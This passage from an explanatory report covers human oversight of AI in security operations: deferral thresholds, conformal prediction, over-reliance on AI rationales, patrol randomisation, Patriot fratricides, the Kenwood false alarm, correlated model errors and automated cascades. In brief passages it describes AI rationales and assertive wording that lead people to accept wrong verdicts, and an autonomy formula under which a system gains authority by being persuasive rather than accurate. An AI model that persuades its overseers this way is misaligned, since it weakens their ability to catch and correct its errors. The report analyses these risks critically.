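| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combined display looks best, but the experiment can't show why. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right or separate the results for its correct and incorrect verdicts. If the AI was usually right, a display that only made people agree with it more would have produced the same pattern. Every alert came with an explanation or score, so some of these displays may also have been worse than showing the verdict alone.

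The sample was also small, with 96 decisions per display. People got about 62 right with the confidence bar and 79 with the combined display. A participant who judges four alerts can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With scores that coarse, the very strong statistical significance in the paper is surprising.

Two of the measures also have misleading names. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so a higher score may mean overtrust. She describes the 23% as justified changes of mind, but as she defines it, the measure counts every change, including those from a right answer to a wrong one. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. She calls the recommendations preliminary.

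In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied people who could question a language model while judging half of their cases. None was a professional analyst. In one task, 34 people judged six emails each, half of them phishing. In the other, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity judged four samples of network traffic, half of them intrusions.

With the model's help, people's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 for intrusions. In both tasks, people with the model also did better than the model alone. Most of the improvement on intrusions came from recall, which rose from 59% to 75%. But everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first and then with the model, so practice may explain part of the gain.

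The conversations also show how people responded to the model's wording. In the phishing task, about half its answers were definitive, such as a flat statement that an email was phishing, and the rest were more cautious. The odds that a participant followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the answer was definitive. The researchers did not vary the wording, so this is a correlation, and the model may have sounded surer about easier emails.

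Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times and kept a wrong answer despite good advice 14 times, so their relative AI reliance was about 67%. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one 8 times. The paper doesn't report how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice, so their relative self-reliance can't be calculated.

The study shows that a model can help non-experts, but not whether its explanations contributed. In the phishing task, 98% of the answers pointed to specific parts of the email, so there were few answers without such explanations to compare them with. The phishing task used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the intrusion task used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations for wrong answers are probably more convincing.

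Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI's recommendations. They report that people accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than cautious ones, even when the alerts were of similar quality. Frequent high-confidence recommendations also led people to accept the AI's output sooner and with less scrutiny. People who saw a misleading recommendation early kept overriding the system after it improved.

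These findings are plausible, and the one about wording agrees with the phishing study, but the evidence behind them is weak. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants, the size of any effect or any statistical test, and some participants were not analysts. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the system behaved the same way each time. If so, everyone saw the same early errors, and some participants' lasting scepticism may reflect their personalities more than the system's behaviour.

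None of these experiments compared a language model's verdict with and without its rationale on the same security alerts. The general experiments give good reason to expect that a rationale will sometimes persuade people to accept a wrong verdict, but we don't know how large that effect is among working analysts.

### What to show, to whom and when

An explanation is useful only if it could change a decision. Analysts isolate a flagged laptop because its 8.3% probability of an attack is above the 1% threshold, so an explanation would have to cut the odds about ninefold to stop them. A record showing that the IT department was testing the laptop at the time could do that, but a chart of the detector's weights probably couldn't. Explanations matter more for the patient-records server, which analysts should isolate only on strong evidence.

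For most alerts, the hospital group could start by showing the verdict, a calibrated probability, the log records behind the verdict and a note of anything unusual. It should also show the action threshold next to the probability. An analyst who sees only "8%" may close the alert as probably harmless, which is the wrong decision for a laptop.

The group could put the written rationale behind a button and link each claim to a log record to make checking easy. It could also give the language model's verdict in fixed wording, such as "possible attack", and use the calibrated probability to show confidence. That would remove assertive phrasing, which seems to affect people whether or not the model is right.

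Checking evidence takes knowledge as well as time. In *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperley argue that an explanation depends on what its giver and receiver each know. A senior analyst may see at once that a Unix machine doesn't run the Windows command shell, while a trainee may not. Rajhans recommends giving junior analysts written rationales first, but also reports that novices trusted these too readily, so it seems safer to start trainees with log records and a short guide to reading them.

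An air defence crew may have no time to read any explanation, so the useful explanations are those given in training, where operators can learn which kinds of track the system tends to mislabel. In camera screening, the picture is the evidence and looking at it takes seconds, but people can disagree about the same picture, as they allegedly did at Kenwood.

Asking analysts for a first judgement before showing them the AI's verdict should reduce over-reliance, but it takes time and may lead them to reject more good advice. If analysts had to wait 30 seconds for the verdict on each of the 109 daily flags, they would lose about 55 minutes a day. The wait would be wasted on laptops, since isolating them is nearly always the right response. The group could require a first judgement before anyone isolates the server, and on a small random sample of other alerts. The sample would also provide the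 answers needed to measure reliance.

### Testing whether a display does harm

The hospital group can split its results by whether the AI was right, as Bansal and colleagues did. Suppose it randomly assigns 200 past alerts to each of two displays, one with a written rationale and one without, and the AI is right on 160 alerts and wrong on 40 in each group.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
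|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, probability and log records | 136 of 160 | 24 of 40 | 80% |
| The same plus a written rationale | 148 of 160 | 14 of 40 | 81% |

Analysts accepted 26 of the AI's 40 wrong verdicts when they saw the rationale, compared with 16 when they didn't. If the alerts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred tests. Overall accuracy still went up, so a vendor could truthfully say that the rationale helped.

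Suppose the ten extra errors were missed attacks that the AI had labeled harmless, and the twelve errors avoided were needless isolations of clean laptops. Showing the rationale would then save €6,000 and cost €500,000. The group should therefore agree before the test how many more wrong verdicts it would tolerate, and for which kinds of alert.

The same test can show whether analysts are relying on the rationale instead of checking the evidence. They probably are if they open fewer log records and accept more wrong verdicts when a rationale is present.

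The group should test wording separately by showing all analysts the same verdict and records, with a definitive sentence for half of them and a cautious one for the other half. Any difference in how often the two halves accept the verdict then comes from the wording. If the definitive version leads more analysts to accept wrong verdicts, the group should stop using it, unless it also prevents more serious mistakes when the AI is right.

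## Dividing decisions between the AI and its operators

Better displays help only with alerts that an analyst opens, so the hospital group also has to decide which alerts an analyst should open. The system can dismiss an alert, act on it by isolating the laptop, or pass it to a person, which is called deferral. Deferral takes the analyst's time, and she may misjudge the alert.

### Dismissing, acting or deferring

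The 1% threshold for isolating a laptop came from a choice between two options. Suppose the group can now also pay €20 for an analyst to investigate, and that she is always right. For an alert with probability $p$ of being a real attack, the expected costs are:

- dismissing: $p \times €50{,}000$
- isolating: $(1-p) \times €500$
- deferring: €20

Deferring is cheaper than dismissing when $p$ is above 20 / 50,000, or 0.04%. It is cheaper than isolating when $1-p$ is above 20 / 500, which means $p$ is below 96%. So a perfect analyst is worth consulting when $p$ is between 0.04% and 96%. Her opinion is worth most at the old 1% threshold, where either automatic choice would cost about €495 on average.

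*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) traces this approach to a rule that C. Chow published in 1970. In the rule's simplest form, both kinds of error cost the same, and the system should defer when its best guess is too likely to be wrong. If every error cost €500 and a review €20, it would defer whenever its best guess had more than a 4% chance of being wrong. When the two errors have different costs, as they do here, the range of probabilities in which the system defers is not centered on 50%.

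Of the group's 109 daily flags, 8.3% are real attacks, which is well inside the range. Reviewing them all would cost about €2,200 a day and avoid €50,000 of needless isolations. Only about 0.01% of the unflagged alerts are attacks, which is below the range. Checking all 9,891 would cost nearly €200,000 to find one €50,000 attack.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose the analyst misses a share $m$ of real attacks and confirms a share $f$ of harmless alerts. If a review costs $R$, deferring costs

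$$R + p\,m\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,f\,C_{FP}$$

on average. Setting this against the cost of dismissing gives the lower end of the range, and setting it against the cost of isolating gives the upper end:

$$\frac{R + f\,C_{FP}}{(1-m)\,C_{FN} + f\,C_{FP}} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{(1-f)\,C_{FP} - R}{(1-f)\,C_{FP} + m\,C_{FN}}$$

If she misses 10% of real attacks and confirms 2% of harmless alerts, the lower end barely changes, at 30 / 45,010, or about 0.07%. The upper end drops from 96% to 470 / 5,490, or about 8.6%. Above the upper end, the harm from attacks she would wrongly close outweighs the benefit of the clean laptops she would save.

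The flagged alerts are now only just worth reviewing. Having the analyst check all 109 saves about €1,800 a day compared with isolating every laptop immediately, whereas a perfect analyst would save about €48,000. If she missed 11% of attacks instead of 10%, isolating every laptop immediately would be cheaper.

For the patient-records server, where a wrong isolation costs €200,000, the same analyst is worth consulting between about 8.2% and 97.5%. Below 8.2%, her rare false confirmations are too expensive, because each one cuts every hospital off from the records. The group therefore can't set a single range for "alerts that need a human".

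The group also needs the analyst's error rates on the alerts that the system would defer to her. These tend to be ambiguous and are probably harder for her too, so her accuracy over a normal week may overstate her accuracy on them. She may also make different mistakes once she can see the AI's verdict, so the group has to measure how much she relies on it as well as her skill.

### A model in which more review means fewer detections

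*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) applies the same logic to a simulation of a whole operations centre. Three detectors watch the network, individual computers and industrial equipment, and an alarm from any of them counts as an alert. Together they catch 98.4% of attacks and raise an alert on 14.3% of harmless events. Human reviewers catch 90% of the attacks they look at and mistake 5% of the harmless alerts for attacks.

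| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Reviewing everything cuts false alarms about twentyfold, but the reviewers also throw out one in ten of the attacks that the detectors found.

This result depends on what happens to the alerts that nobody reviews. In the model, the system acts on all of them automatically and the action always works. Many centres ignore them instead. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If the simulated centre ignored its unreviewed alerts, detection would rise with review, from about 11% of attacks when it reviewed 12% of alerts to 88.5% when it reviewed them all.

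In Aljumaily and colleagues' model, if costs are fixed and there are enough analysts, it is best to review either every alert or none. This is because reviewers pick alerts at random, so each extra review changes detections and false alarms by the same amount as the last. The equations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review is somewhere in between. Whether full review or none is better depends on the costs. For every 1,000 events in the model, 20 of them attacks, the hospital group's laptop costs give a total of about €91,000 at 12% review and €122,000 at full review. With the server's costs, the totals are about €25 million and €1.5 million.

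Deferring only some alerts to people becomes the best option when the system chooses which ones to defer instead of picking them at random. According to the paper, reviewing alerts in order of priority would generally do better than the random selection it uses. Its model also assumes that detectors fail independently and reviewers never tire, and nobody has compared its numbers with data from a real security operations centre.

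### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule depends only on the model's uncertainty. *Learning to defer* also accounts for how good the person is at the type of case being decided. Developers use records of people's decisions on similar cases to train the model together with a second component, which assigns each case to the model or the person.

Suppose two laptop alerts each have a 5% probability of being an attack. One involves a tunnel into the network, a familiar pattern for which analysts miss only 2% of real attacks. The other involves an unfamiliar technique, for which they miss half. If analysts wrongly confirm 2% of harmless alerts in both cases, deferring to them costs about €80 on average for the tunnel alert and about €1,280 for the unfamiliar one. Isolating either laptop immediately costs €475. The group should ask an analyst about the tunnel and isolate the other laptop, which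 is the reverse of the common advice to send novel cases to people.

The records are hard to get. To learn that analysts miss half the attacks of some type, the system needs many attacks of that type with known outcomes, but the attacks analysts missed are the least likely to be recorded. The records also go out of date when experienced analysts leave.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* lets a system decide when to defer without relying on the model's probabilities being calibrated. The system outputs the set of labels it can't rule out, which may contain "attack", "harmless", both or neither. If the set contains only one label, the system acts on it, and otherwise it defers.

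To build these sets, developers take past alerts whose true labels they know and score each one by subtracting the probability the model gave the correct label from 100%. If the model gave a real attack a 30% chance of being an attack, the score is 70%. They then find the cut-off that 90% of the scores fall at or below. For a new alert, the system scores each possible label the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off. As long as new alerts resemble the old ones, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

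That guarantee is almost worthless when attacks are rare, because the hospital group could meet it by labelling every alert "harmless", which is correct 99.9% of the time. Class-conditional conformal prediction solves this by finding one cut-off from past attacks and another from past harmless alerts, so that the 90% guarantee holds for attacks and harmless alerts separately.

Singh and colleagues compared these methods in July 2026 on 15 public datasets in which one outcome was less common, including card fraud, loan defaults and truck failures. None of the datasets came from a security operations centre. They tested seven kinds of classifier with three calibration settings and repeated each combination ten times. On average, the sets contained the correct label for 30.5% of the rarer cases with a single cut-off and 92.2% with separate cut-offs. For some models, the sets produced with a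 single cut-off contained the correct label for under 1% of truck failures.

They then assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a missed case and 0.5 to a review. Deferring the ambiguous cases cost an average of 0.313 per case, which is 39% less than the 0.510 for a threshold chosen from those costs. A plain 50% threshold cost 0.682. But another table in the paper gives the cost of the cost-based threshold as 0.340, without explaining the difference, and the saving against that figure would be only 8%.

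The saving also depends on the reviewers, whom the researchers simulated. The main calculation assumes they are always right, and a further analysis found that deferral still produced a saving as long as they were wrong less than 18% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to the hospital group, whose missed attacks cost 100 times as much as its false alarms. For the group, reviewing a flagged laptop is no longer worthwhile once reviewers miss about 10% of attacks.

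It would also need more carefully chosen error limits than the benchmark's. A 90% guarantee for attacks and for harmless alerts could let the system rule out "attack" for one real attack a day and "harmless" for 999 harmless alerts a day. If "attack" were the only label left on those 999, the system would isolate ten times as many clean laptops as it does now. Tighter limits would leave both labels on more alerts, which analysts would then have to review. In one benchmark result, the system deferred 72% of cases. For the hospital group, this would mean about 7,200 reviews a day, costing €144,000.

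### When analyst time runs out

If each €20 review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 109 daily flags takes about 36 hours of work. If the group has only 16 hours available, it has to choose which flags to review.

The analyst's time is most useful on alerts where her answer is likely to improve on what the system would do alone, and these aren't always the alerts most likely to be attacks. The group should work out how much each review would save compared with the best automatic response, then divide that by the minutes the review takes. The table shows the results for the analyst who misses 10% of attacks and confirms 2% of harmless alerts as attacks. The server review takes an hour and costs €60.

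| Alert | Chance of attack | Best automatic response | Its expected cost | Expected cost with review | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records server | 30% | Leave connected | €15,000 | €4,360 | €177 |
| Laptop | 1% | Isolate | €495 | €80 | €21 |
| Laptop | 8% | Isolate | €460 | €429 | €1.50 |
| Laptop | 30% | Isolate | €350 | €1,527 | None |

The 30% laptop should never reach an analyst, and the 1% laptop is worth 14 times as much of her time as the 8% one. A queue sorted by probability would instead rank the 30% laptop level with the server and put the 1% laptop last.

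The ranking doesn't account for delay. An hour's wait may let an attacker move from one laptop to a whole ward, so the system should automatically isolate the device or dismiss the alert once a review would come too late. The group has to choose this default in advance for each kind of alert. Otherwise, alerts at the bottom of the queue will usually get no response.

Queues also grow without limit if alerts arrive faster than analysts can clear them. Singh and colleagues suggest loosening the error limit when this happens, so the system defers fewer cases, which keeps the queue short but lets more mistakes through. An attacker who noticed this could set off hundreds of ambiguous alerts before the real attack, so the security team should treat a sudden rise in deferrals as a warning sign.

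### Patrols and attackers who watch them

Ranking works for alerts because the group's decision to review an alert doesn't change it, but attackers who study a patrol's habits respond to them. A *security game* is a mathematical model of this situation, in which the defender chooses how often to guard each target and the attacker observes these frequencies before choosing where to strike.

Suppose one patrol guards an airport terminal, where a successful attack would cause a loss of 6, and a car park, where it would cause a loss of 3. An attack on a guarded target fails. If the patrol guards the terminal a fraction $q$ of the time, an attack on the terminal causes an expected loss of $6(1-q)$ and an attack on the car park causes $3q$. The attacker picks the larger. The defender does best by making them equal:

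$$6(1-q) = 3q \quad\text{so}\quad q = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The expected loss is then 2, whichever target the attacker chooses. If the patrol always guards the terminal, the attacker will choose the car park and the loss is 3. Tossing a coin each day is no better, because the terminal is unguarded half the time and an attack on it causes an expected loss of 3.

The choice must also be random from day to day. A fixed rota of two days at the terminal and one at the car park has the right proportions, but an attacker who knew the rota would strike the terminal on the third day and cause the full loss of 6.

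Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in August 2007. It randomised the police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the dog patrols in the terminals. Its developers at the University of Southern California designed it to allow for several types of attacker with different aims, weighted by how likely each type was. Police could override the schedule, and ARMOR warned them if their changes seemed to weaken the randomisation. Attacks on airports are so rare that the airport's record can't show whether the system prevented any.

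Overrides are a problem because each one can look sensible. When the system sends the patrol to the car park, a commander may reasonably object that the terminal matters more. If she overrides half of these instructions, the patrol guards the terminal five days in six and the expected loss rises to 2.5. If she overrides all of them, the expected loss rises to 3.

As with the two railway stations, the commander's supervisors can't judge any single day's advice right or wrong, because the policy has to leave the terminal unguarded a third of the time. They therefore can't use the usual measures of reliance, but they can check how often the patrol was at the terminal. Over 90 days, it should be there on about 60, and chance would rarely take this above 69. If it was there on 75, the commander has probably been overriding the system in favor of the terminal.

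She may still have good reasons for some overrides. If an informant says that an attack on the terminal is planned for Friday, the system's probabilities are out of date, and she should guard the terminal that day. Logging the reason for each override would help distinguish such cases from a general preference for the terminal.

### Checks with a minute to decide

Giving a person the final decision helps only if she has the time and information to reach a different one. In the deferral formula, an operator who approves everything misses no attacks but also confirms every harmless alert. Consulting her therefore leads to the same result as acting automatically and costs €20 more.

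This happened with the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not answered the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

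The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had followed the rules of engagement. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew also lacked a good second source of information because the battery was operating without its full communications links.

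In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month and some 60 batteries were operating. With that many observations, even a tiny error rate could be expected to kill someone. The board noted that the batteries' largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and called for more operator control.

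Giving the crew more control would not have helped much without more time or better information. They could have been killed if they had waited while an apparent missile approached, so even a careful operator might have fired. The useful changes are those made before the decision to fire, such as stricter criteria for classifying a track as a missile and reliable links to other radars.

### A check lost in the handover

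At Kenwood High School in October 2025, people had enough time and the human check worked, but not everyone learned the result. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

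Cancelling an alert was supposed to end the matter, but other administrators also received alerts and cancellations, for awareness only. According to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), Omnilert says that everyone who got the alert was told of the cancellation, and that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that, according to a school district spokesperson, the principal was at first unaware of the cancellation. Both statements can be true if the principal was sent the notification but hadn't read it.

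The message also changed as people passed it on. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That wording left out that the report had started with software and that someone had already rejected it.

Sending alerts to more people can increase false alarms. Suppose ten people receive a false alert, any of them can call the police, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them calls is nearly 10%. Extra reviewers reduce false alarms only if the response requires their agreement.

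School officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended, according to The Banner, and the district announced retraining about a week later. The students' lawsuit alleges that the schools used the system with no protocols against false alerts, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). Retraining might help, but it relies on a frightened person remembering the procedure. Sending a link to the live alert instead of a screenshot would be more dependable, because anyone who opened it would see whether it had been cancelled. Police could also check an alert's status with the reviewers before sending armed officers.

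### What security experts would automate

For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, most of them in charge of security at their organisations, about which tasks they would hand to AI. They used a scale with five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI does | Tasks the experts suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person's decision | Summarising information about risks, drafting policies |
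| 2 | Proposes an action for approval | Isolating machines or installing fixes in a major incident |
| 3 | Acts unless a person vetoes it | Actions that are far-reaching or hard to reverse |
| 4 | Acts and then informs a person | Configuring firewalls, testing defences by attacking them |
| 5 | Acts without reporting each action | Managing user privileges, continuous monitoring |

The experts wanted people to keep strategy, crisis communication and decisions that depend on knowing the organisation. For other tasks, they considered urgency, how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. If an attack could do serious damage and the response was reversible, they preferred that the AI act too soon and someone reverse the action later. This agrees with the threshold formula, since a false alarm does little harm when the action can be reversed.

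Some of the experts' choices are harder to defend. They placed isolating machines at level 2 because of its possible consequences, but one of them also said that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection. Approval at night may take longer than that. User privileges are a strange choice for level 5, because a wrongly granted privilege can give an attacker access to everything. The experts also had trouble applying level 3, perhaps because a veto, like the Patriot crews' power to hold fire, is useful only when there is enough time to use it.

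The interviews took place between November 2023 and January 2024, when most of the experts still regarded AI in their daily work as hypothetical. Their views may well have changed now that companies such as Elastic let agents investigate alerts before any analyst sees them.

Mohsin and colleagues propose a similar scale, from 0 for manual work to 4 for full autonomy. Their AI isolates ordinary computers by itself (level 3), but when it prepares to isolate a critical server, it waits for an analyst to confirm (level 2). This is close to the division that follows from the costs for the hospital group.

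They also offer a formula for choosing the level:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here $A$ is autonomy, $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ is its risk and $T$ is trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. A serious flaw in the formula is that high trust leads to high autonomy even when complexity and risk are at their maximum. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, such a task gets an autonomy of 0.9, which puts it at level 4. Trust in turn depends partly on how well the AI explains itself, so a system could gain autonomy by being more persuasive without being more accurate. The formula also leaves out how often the human reviewer is wrong.

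The hospital group can instead set its levels from the deferral ranges and give the AI more authority as evidence from live use accumulates. With the analyst who misses 10% of attacks, the system would isolate a laptop by itself when the probability of an attack is above 8.6%, tell the analysts afterwards and make the isolation easy to reverse. It would defer laptop alerts between 0.07% and 8.6% to an analyst and dismiss those below 0.07%. It would need a person's approval to isolate the records server at any probability, because the group's estimates of error rates at probabilities near 97.5% will be too rough to justify shutting off patient records automatically.

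## Testing components together when each is understood alone

The hospital group has tested its detector, measured how its analysts respond to flags and decided which machines the system may isolate by itself. In use, these parts affect one another. For example, isolating a server moves its work onto other servers, which may then look suspiciously busy. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to foresee even when people understand each part. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that individually safe agents may be unsafe together.

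### Three accounts of why parts mislead

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, has simple rules. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Yet one pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Mathematicians have proved that Life can carry out any computation, so no general method can tell whether a given pattern will eventually die out, and often the only way to find out is to run it.

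In Conway's Game of Life, all the rules are known, and the only difficulty is working out their consequences. In an operations centre, people may also not know how the parts are connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in ways operators can't see or expect and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interactions. His theory gives no estimate of how often such accidents will happen, so it is hard to use for deciding whether a particular system is safe enough.

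The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), stresses that accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought it most likely crashed because its software treated a brief false signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines in mid-air. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because she thinks engineers can prevent such accidents by controlling how parts interact. This requires knowing what kinds of interaction to look for.

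### Shared errors

Suppose the group adds a second detector that also misses 10% of attacks, and flags an alert if either detector does. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 1% of attacks (10% of 10%). If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. With ten attacks a day, missed attacks would cost on average either €5,000 or €50,000 a day, and the group can't tell which by testing each detector separately.

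Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each detector misses a share $m$ of attacks and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, so the second detector would prevent only about half of the misses.

In the group's shadow run, the detector missed 30 of the 300 attacks and the analysts missed 50. If their errors had been independent, about 5 attacks would have got past both, but 20 did. The analysts couldn't see the detector's flags, so the overlap is probably there because some attacks are hard for both to catch.

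Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of over 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. If the group replaces its second model with a more accurate one, the two models' errors may therefore become less independent.

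The group still needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same alert, which the 60% doesn't measure. A verdict on an alert is either "attack" or "harmless", so two models that are both wrong always agree. Shared errors also weaken designs like AIDA, in which one agent judges another's conclusions. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

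*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested whether a majority vote among models improves accuracy. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

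A security team could send an alert to an analyst whenever any model flags it, rather than only when a majority do. One correct model would then be enough to catch an attack. But if 15 models each have a false alarm rate of 1%, and their false alarms are independent, the hospital group would get about 1,400 false flags a day.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. I would not rely on the size of that gap. If an error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have little else in common. The human figures also come from a different study.

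A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as network traffic instead of records from individual computers. The group still has to test both checks on the same attacks. Showing that the pair misses at most 1% of attacks takes as many test attacks as showing the same for a single detector.

### Feedback

In a feedback loop, a system's actions change its later inputs. Suppose the group's software isolates a laptop when its score rises above 1% and reconnects it when the score falls below 1%. A compromised laptop sends suspicious traffic, so its score rises and the software isolates it. The isolated laptop can no longer send that traffic, so its score falls and the software reconnects it even though it is still compromised.

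*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a simpler problem with thresholds. When a score hovers around a cut-off, tiny changes keep reversing the decision, and a chain of such rules can amplify the instability. A common remedy is to use two cut-offs, so that the software isolates a laptop when its score rises above 1% and reconnects it only when the score falls below 0.5%. This prevents repeated switching caused by random noise, but it wouldn't keep the attacker out, because isolation could push the score close to zero. To keep the attacker out, the group needs to require an investigation before reconnecting a laptop.

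The best-documented example of feedback between automated systems comes from finance. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official investigation. On an afternoon when investors were nervous, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Automated high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even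 though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these traders accounted for about 49% of the volume but increased their holdings by only about 200 contracts.

The program's rule was easy to understand, and high volume often does mean there are plenty of buyers. The same firm had made a similarly large sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. A test of the new program on a calm day could easily have gone well.

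Investigators did not blame any one participant. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. Chilton, a commissioner of one of the two regulators that investigated, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

The hospital group could create a similar loop if an agent scans the network more often when alerts increase. If its scans look like an attacker's, they will set off more alerts, and the agent will scan even more.

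### Cascades

In a cascade, the failure of one part makes others fail. Suppose the group's appointment system runs on ten servers that carry 80 units of load each. Because an unusually high load can signal an attack, a rule isolates any server with a load above 88.

One false alarm isolates a healthy server. The other nine now share all 800 units, or 88.9 each, so the rule isolates them as well and the appointment system goes down. The rule worked correctly on each of those nine servers, and each isolation could be explained briefly and accurately. An attacker who knew the rule could shut down the system by causing one false alarm.

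With twenty servers, the first false alarm is harmless, because the remaining nineteen carry 84.2 units each. The second leaves eighteen servers with 88.9 each, and the rule isolates them all. In general, $n$ servers can lose $k$ safely if

$$\frac{80n}{n-k} \le 88 \quad\text{so}\quad k \le \frac{n}{11}$$

Suppose each server has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day and staff restore isolated servers overnight. The system with ten servers would go down about once every ten days, and the one with twenty about once every two months. But these rates hold only if false alarms are independent. A bad update to the detector could cause false alarms on many servers at once, just as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024.

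The flash crash also spread by a cascade. When prices plunged, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped buying at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Some trades went through at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% higher or lower than shortly before.

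False statements can cascade too, like the made-up network addresses that spoiled two of Albanese and colleagues' reports. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how one false claim spreads among agents that read each other's output. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from a colleague who holds it, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent who holds it drops it. If every agent reads $k$ others, an initially rare error spreads when

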